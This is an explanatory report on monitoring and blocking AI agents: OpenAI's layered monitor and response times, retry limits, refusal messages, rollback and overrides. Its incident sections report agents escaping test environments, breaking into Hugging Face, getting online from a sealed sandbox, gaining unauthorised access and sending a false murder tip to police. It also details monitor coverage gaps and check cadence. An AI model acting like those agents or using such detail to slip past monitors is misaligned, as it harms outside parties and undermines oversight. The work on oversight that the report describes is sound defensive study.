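OpenAI uses a model to screen its internal coding traffic so that staff have fewer decisions to make. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring 99.9% of this traffic. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's private reasoning, and the more serious cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions.

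With so few alerts, people have time to examine each one, but the low number could also mean that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently. This is a limited check, because employees report only what they notice.

The monitoring also focused on coding and gave less attention to research work such as training and testing models. This gap mattered in July, when agents in a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, another alert led staff to take an affected service offline. They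 made some repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

People read both alerts and acted on them, but they didn't recognise how serious the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time how significant the communication among the agents was. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

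OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and its rules for responding. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

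Under the new rules, the staff on call need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Some harmless experiments will stop because nobody could clear them within half an hour.

OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and how to respond at each level of severity. These behaviours include trying to get past a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation, and getting past another organisation's security. A related protocol will specify who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. If there had been a clear rule about boundary violations in June, the decision might have gone to somebody more senior.

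By the end of October, the monitoring had several layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They are meant to flag too much rather than miss things, and a random 5% of what they clear is reviewed anyway to help reveal what they miss. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, a third model investigates the wider context, for example by checking what a test was for. One kind of investigator looks for incidents that may need somebody to intervene.

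Internal coding work and training runs for the most advanced models skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer model, which checks them whenever the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work. A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

These limits can add up to 90 minutes for a serious action, with 30 minutes for a check, then 30 for a notification, and then 30 while staff decide whether the alert is false. Most steps should be faster. Ninety minutes is quick enough to interrupt an agent slowly working its way through a network, but not to save the PocketOS database, which was gone in nine seconds.

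OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it improved its monitoring, so the replay doesn't show how well the system detects unfamiliar behaviour. The earlier warning would also have helped only if staff had decided to stop the agents, which they didn't do in June.

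Monitoring coverage has also grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by mid-November the company was monitoring all internal deployments where its frontier models use tools.

### From the first action to the stop

Organisations often report response time from the alert, which leaves out the time the agent spent out of scope before anyone noticed. Five disclosures from 2026 give enough dates to separate the two periods. All involve agents that an AI company or an outside tester was training or testing.

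| Incident | First out-of-scope action to discovery | Discovery to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity test, July | Up to three days | About an hour |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | 11 days after they reached the internet | About a day |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Within 15 minutes | More than two hours |
| Claude in outside cybersecurity tests, from April | About three months for the earliest | Same day |
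| Claude's false police tip, July | 72 days | Too late to stop |

AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the out-of-scope behaviour had begun as early as 25 July, three days before the institute's general network security monitoring caught it. AISI says that a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

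In September, an OpenAI agent in training got online from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) puts the delay at two and a half hours.

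The three-minute acknowledgement would count as a fast response, but it had no effect on the agent. To find its real response time, an organisation should measure until the agent's last action. It can do this in a drill by raising a false alarm about a harmless agent and timing how long the agent keeps running. A drill would also reveal a broken automatic stop before a real incident.

Some incidents were discovered without an alert. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests when it reviewed old transcripts. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, but the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

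The police tip took even longer to find. On 18 July, a Claude model in an automated test submitted false information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Stopping the model then could not have helped, because it had submitted the form more than two months earlier. Only a check before submission would have prevented the false tip.

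Five incidents are too few to show what is typical, and companies are more likely to publish some kinds of incident than others. These five do show that the two delays are largely separate problems. AISI and Anthropic needed to find out sooner, while in September OpenAI found out quickly but couldn't stop the agent.

The systems also differ in what happens if nobody responds. The classifier that Anthropic built for its own cybersecurity tests blocks the call and ends the task before it alerts anyone, so a slow response causes only delay. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions also pauses the agent before alerting anyone. But when a system pages staff who can choose to stop an experiment, the agent keeps running while they decide. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working on would remove this delay if it works more reliably than the one in September.

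### Telling everyone else affected

Stopping the agent doesn't inform the outsiders it has affected. They may not notice the problem themselves, and they may need to cancel credentials, check their records or warn their own customers.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face held the data, and each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, when its staff came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

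The model's developer also needs to know, since the same model may be running elsewhere. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and on 3 August told OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI plans to agree on clearer rules for such notifications with the organisations that test its models.

Public disclosure can also speed up detection at other companies. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own incidents. Without that disclosure, the April case might have gone unnoticed for longer.

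The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic found it. They hadn't seen it earlier because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to WSVN's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but nobody at the department had a reason to look for the tip or ask who had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Khaleej Times, citing Axios, reported that the White House now requires AI companies to report and correct security incidents.

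## What the agent does after a block

A block stops one tool call, but the agent is usually partway through a task. The harness can then end the session, ask a person, or return the refusal to the agent so it can look for a permitted way to continue.

| Response | What the agent receives | The rest of the task |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Nothing, because the harness stops querying the model | Stops, perhaps half finished |
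| Ask a person | Nothing until the person answers, then the tool's result or a refusal | Waits |
| Return the refusal | A message that the call didn't run, usually with a reason | Continues |

Ending the session is too drastic for routine work. At auto mode's March error rate, a false block would end about one in three sessions with 100 reviewed calls. Asking a person every time brings back the interruptions that reviewer models are supposed to remove. Claude Code and Codex therefore normally return the refusal to the agent. Anthropic says a false block then sets the agent back by a single retry, after which it usually finds another way. Returning a refusal requires a synchronous check, so that the verdict arrives before the call runs.

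### What a refusal contains

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example tries to push its fix to a public repository. A useful refusal might look like this:

```
RESULT   The push did not run.
RULE     Pushes may go only to acme/billing.
REASON   "demo" points to acme/public-demo, which is public.
NEXT     Push to acme/billing, or stop and ask the user.
         Do not publish this code anywhere else.
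```

An agent may treat a block as one more technical obstacle. Claude Code returns its refusals with an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. In most sessions, the reason given is only the name of the rule that the reviewer matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasoning and instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Codex reports a timeout differently, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action was unsafe.

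In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, Codex continued by a safer route after four of the reviewer's seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Seven denials are too few for a reliable rate, but Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials in internal use. They don't say how they judged which solutions were acceptable.

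### Whether the reason helps

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking an agent's tool calls with and without giving a reason. The system checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. It was tested on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. After a block, one version told the agent only that the call hadn't run, while the other named the rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

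| | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Four of the five models completed more tasks when given the reason, but the largest completed fewer. Each task ran only once per version, so some of these differences may be chance.

Even with a reason, the recovery rate was far below OpenAI's. The models were much smaller, and some of the blocked calls had no permitted version. For example, an agent that tries to change an order without the customer's confirmation can ask for it and try again, but if the order belongs to somebody else, the agent can only give up.

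Software can sometimes find a permitted version of a blocked action. Suppose 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget are already spent and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the system can suggest 40 and prove that the rules permit it. In a replay of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, Sankar and colleagues' program found a permitted edit for 88, in a median of two milliseconds. They haven't yet connected the program to a running agent.

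*KAIJU* (2026) argues against giving reasons, because a detailed refusal teaches the model the policy's limits and so lets it adapt its next attempt. In its design, the model learns only that a step failed. This protects against a hijacked agent but withholds the information an honest agent needs to correct a mistake. At the other extreme, Sapien returns the argument that failed and the code of the condition it failed. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule without explaining how the check recognises a violation.

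Agents also differ in how much they heed a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned a refusal instead of results when its documents couldn't answer a question. On these questions, the refusals raised the rate at which agents admitted they didn't know the answer from 24.4% to 83.7% for three models, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, raising the rate to 17.3%. A failed search differs from a policy block, and a blocked call has no effect even if the agent ignores the message. But the result is a reason to test how each model responds to refusals before relying on it to change course.

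### When blocking helps the agent finish

Blocking an action can make a task more likely to succeed if the action would have ruined it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this in τ²-bench's airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. If an agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports success and the agent may too, but the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 78% of failures were of this kind, with no error from the tool.

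Reddy and colleagues added four checks in ordinary code. Each check reads the proposed call and the current database, and either allows the call or returns a refusal with a reason. If a check crashes, the call still runs.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check blocked at least one call | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| No check blocked anything | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
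| All | 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% |

The checks blocked 132 calls in 83 of the 250 runs. Most of the improvement came from tasks where they blocked something, as expected if the blocks caused it. The small rise on other tasks could be chance. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same overall gain. The agent also became more consistent, with its chance of completing a task in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

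In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and at most once in 16 without them. The cancellation check read the booking from the database, so the false information did not affect its result.

An audit compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. It pooled several runs, so its totals differ from the 132 above.

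| Check | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken rule out | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Wrongly priced or forbidden changes to bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check provided nearly all the benefit and was the only check whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. Fixed rules make the same decision every time, so they also repeat their mistakes.

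The checks didn't help everywhere. In retail tasks, the tools already reject forbidden requests, so the added checks mostly duplicated them. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a coding error blocked corrected retries, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. On a general tool-use benchmark, a check blocked nothing in 200 tasks. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the agent did worse on three tasks where the checks blocked calls.

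Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline's policy but tested them on a single set of tasks, so they can't rule out that the rules fit those tasks unusually well. LeanGuard's results suggest that the benefit isn't general. Agents completed 70.9% of τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks with LeanGuard and 72.7% with no checks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers could confirm only 33 forbidden changes by the unguarded agents, so there was much less silent damage to prevent.

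### Repeated attempts

After a refusal, the agent may not find another way. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Claude Code and Codex limit such loops by counting blocks.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on blocks in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Wider limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
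| At the limit | A person approves each action | Codex ends the turn with a warning |

In Claude Code, approving the action in question turns auto mode back on. When no person was available to ask, Claude Code originally ended the process at the limit on blocks. Now the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a run of false blocks from ending a long overnight job, but it also removes the limit's main protection in sessions nobody is watching. An organisation that runs agents this way needs its own alert for repeated blocks.

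False blocks alone are very unlikely to reach the limit of three in a row, but they could reach the limit of 20 in total during a very long session. If false blocks were independent and occurred at auto mode's March rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three calls. At the same rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would collect 20 false blocks, on average, in 5,000 reviewed calls.

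However, false blocks aren't independent. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. How much a second block should raise suspicion therefore depends on its cause. In the earlier example, where one call in 1,000 was out of scope, a single flag meant about a 17% chance that the flagged call was out of scope. A second, independent flag would raise that to about 98%, but if the reviewer is missing the same fact both times, the chance stays near 17%. A block from a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule, is stronger evidence than a second block from the same reviewer.

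The response to a retry should also depend on what the agent changed. If it corrects the address and pushes to `acme/billing`, the reason for the block no longer applies. But if it tries to send the same code to another public site, it is pursuing the blocked goal after being given a clear reason not to. That attempt should move the action to a higher severity tier, which can turn an alert into a block in the cost model. It should also raise suspicion about the agent's other calls, since it shows that a refusal won't necessarily stop the agent.

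A simple count of consecutive blocks can't show this distinction. In both products, the count returns to zero when the reviewer allows any action, even one unrelated to the blocked goal. Counting attempts by what they would achieve, such as "publish the billing code", would be more informative, but a model would probably have to judge which attempts would achieve the same thing.

### Work already done

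The steps before a blocked call may already have taken effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises the errors, writes a note on fixing them, and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may include the key, which could then end up in the message.

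Cordon deals with this by staging changes, keeping them provisional until it has checked the whole task. It writes the note to a private copy of the files and queues the message. It also records which results came from which, so it can trace the message back to the log. If the task passes the check, Cordon saves the note and sends the message. If not, it discards both.

Without staging, somebody has to undo the steps with compensating actions. The idea comes from databases, where a long job called a saga pairs each step with another that reverses its effect. The table applies both methods to Chen and colleagues' example, assuming the system detects the leak after the last step.

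| Step | Without staging | Compensating action | With staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | The key is in the agent's context | Replace the key | The same |
| Write the note | The note is among the real files | Restore the earlier version | The note is only in the private copy |
| Message the team | Colleagues may have read the key | Delete the message and replace the key | The message is still in the queue |

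Replacing the key limits the damage, but it may interrupt other software that uses the old one. Deleting the message doesn't erase what people remember from reading it. Staging avoids the problems with the message, but it can't undo the agent's reading of the logs. It also works badly when the next step needs a real reply from outside. For example, an agent can't choose a hotel near a meeting until the other attendees have accepted the invitation.

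Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while imitations of existing defences, not the actual products, stopped 14. The workflows depended on combinations of steps, which Cordon's designers had in mind from the start.

Compensation is also difficult because the system first has to determine what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error from a web service doesn't prove that the request had no effect. A payment service might complete a refund and then lose the connection, so an agent that retries could refund the customer twice.

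The system also needs the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to work out how to undo each step, because the model may invent an operation or supply the wrong details. If several agents have changed the same records, reversing one agent's work may damage another's. Compensating actions are themselves tool calls, so they should pass through the same checks as any others.

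*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether someone can undo them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Blocking every action that is hard to undo would be too strict, however. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that looks for a way to reverse each proposed call and can refuse the call if it finds none. In the paper's retail tests, the check most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request.

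Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

### Who can override a block

The agent should never be able to override a block, and the user should be able to override only some of them. In Claude Code, a user can approve a recently blocked action from a list or by describing it in a message. Like an original request, the message has to be specific, so "you can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one. Approval can't override a hard deny or an administrator's fixed prohibition.

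Both products send their list of blocked actions to the person running the session, so when an action would affect someone else's data, the list doesn't reach the holder of that data. An organisation that wants the holder to decide has to set fixed prohibitions for such data and have the holder approve any exceptions.

Anyone who examines an override later needs a record of the exact call, the rule, the reason for the block, who overrode it and why. On-screen notices aren't enough for this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's notice leaves out the command or web address, and its list of denied actions shows a description written by the agent. To capture the exact command, an organisation has to attach a script that runs at each denial. The list of denied actions also omits blocks that occur because the reviewer failed to give a verdict.

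Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests to a company's logging system. At OpenAI, an AI model uses these logs to investigate security alerts, and staff then review its analysis. OpenAI also tracks how often the sandbox blocks requests, to find settings that need adjusting.

### Correcting false blocks without loosening the policy

False blocks give people a reason to add exceptions, which few then have reason to remove. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code users had an allow rule for shell commands in mid-2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each exception may be sensible when the user adds it, but together they can leave little for the reviewer to check.

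The correction should be no broader than the mistake. Anthropic's documentation suggests a different fix for each of three situations:

- If the agent needs a destination throughout its work, such as the company's own package server, add it to the list of trusted places.
- If a command should always run without review, add an allow rule for that command.
- If the user wanted the action only this once, say so and let the agent retry.

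Administrators sometimes loosen a policy by accident. Claude Code's settings combine an organisation's own rules with the built-in ones only if the list includes the entry `"$defaults"`. An administrator who adds one hard deny to make the policy stricter, but forgets that entry, discards the built-in rule against data exfiltration. A command that prints the rules in force would reveal the mistake.

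The people who maintain a policy also get one-sided evidence, because users complain when a check stops their work but rarely report an action it should have stopped. An audit like Reddy and colleagues' corrects for this by counting right and wrong blocks for each rule. It would justify rewriting the baggage check while leaving the cancellation check alone, whereas a general complaint about too many blocks might lead somebody to weaken both.

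An organisation can test each proposed exception by running the new policy against the false block that prompted it and a collection of past blocks that somebody has confirmed were correct. The exception is too broad if it would have allowed any of the correctly blocked actions. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date means that somebody has to justify keeping it.
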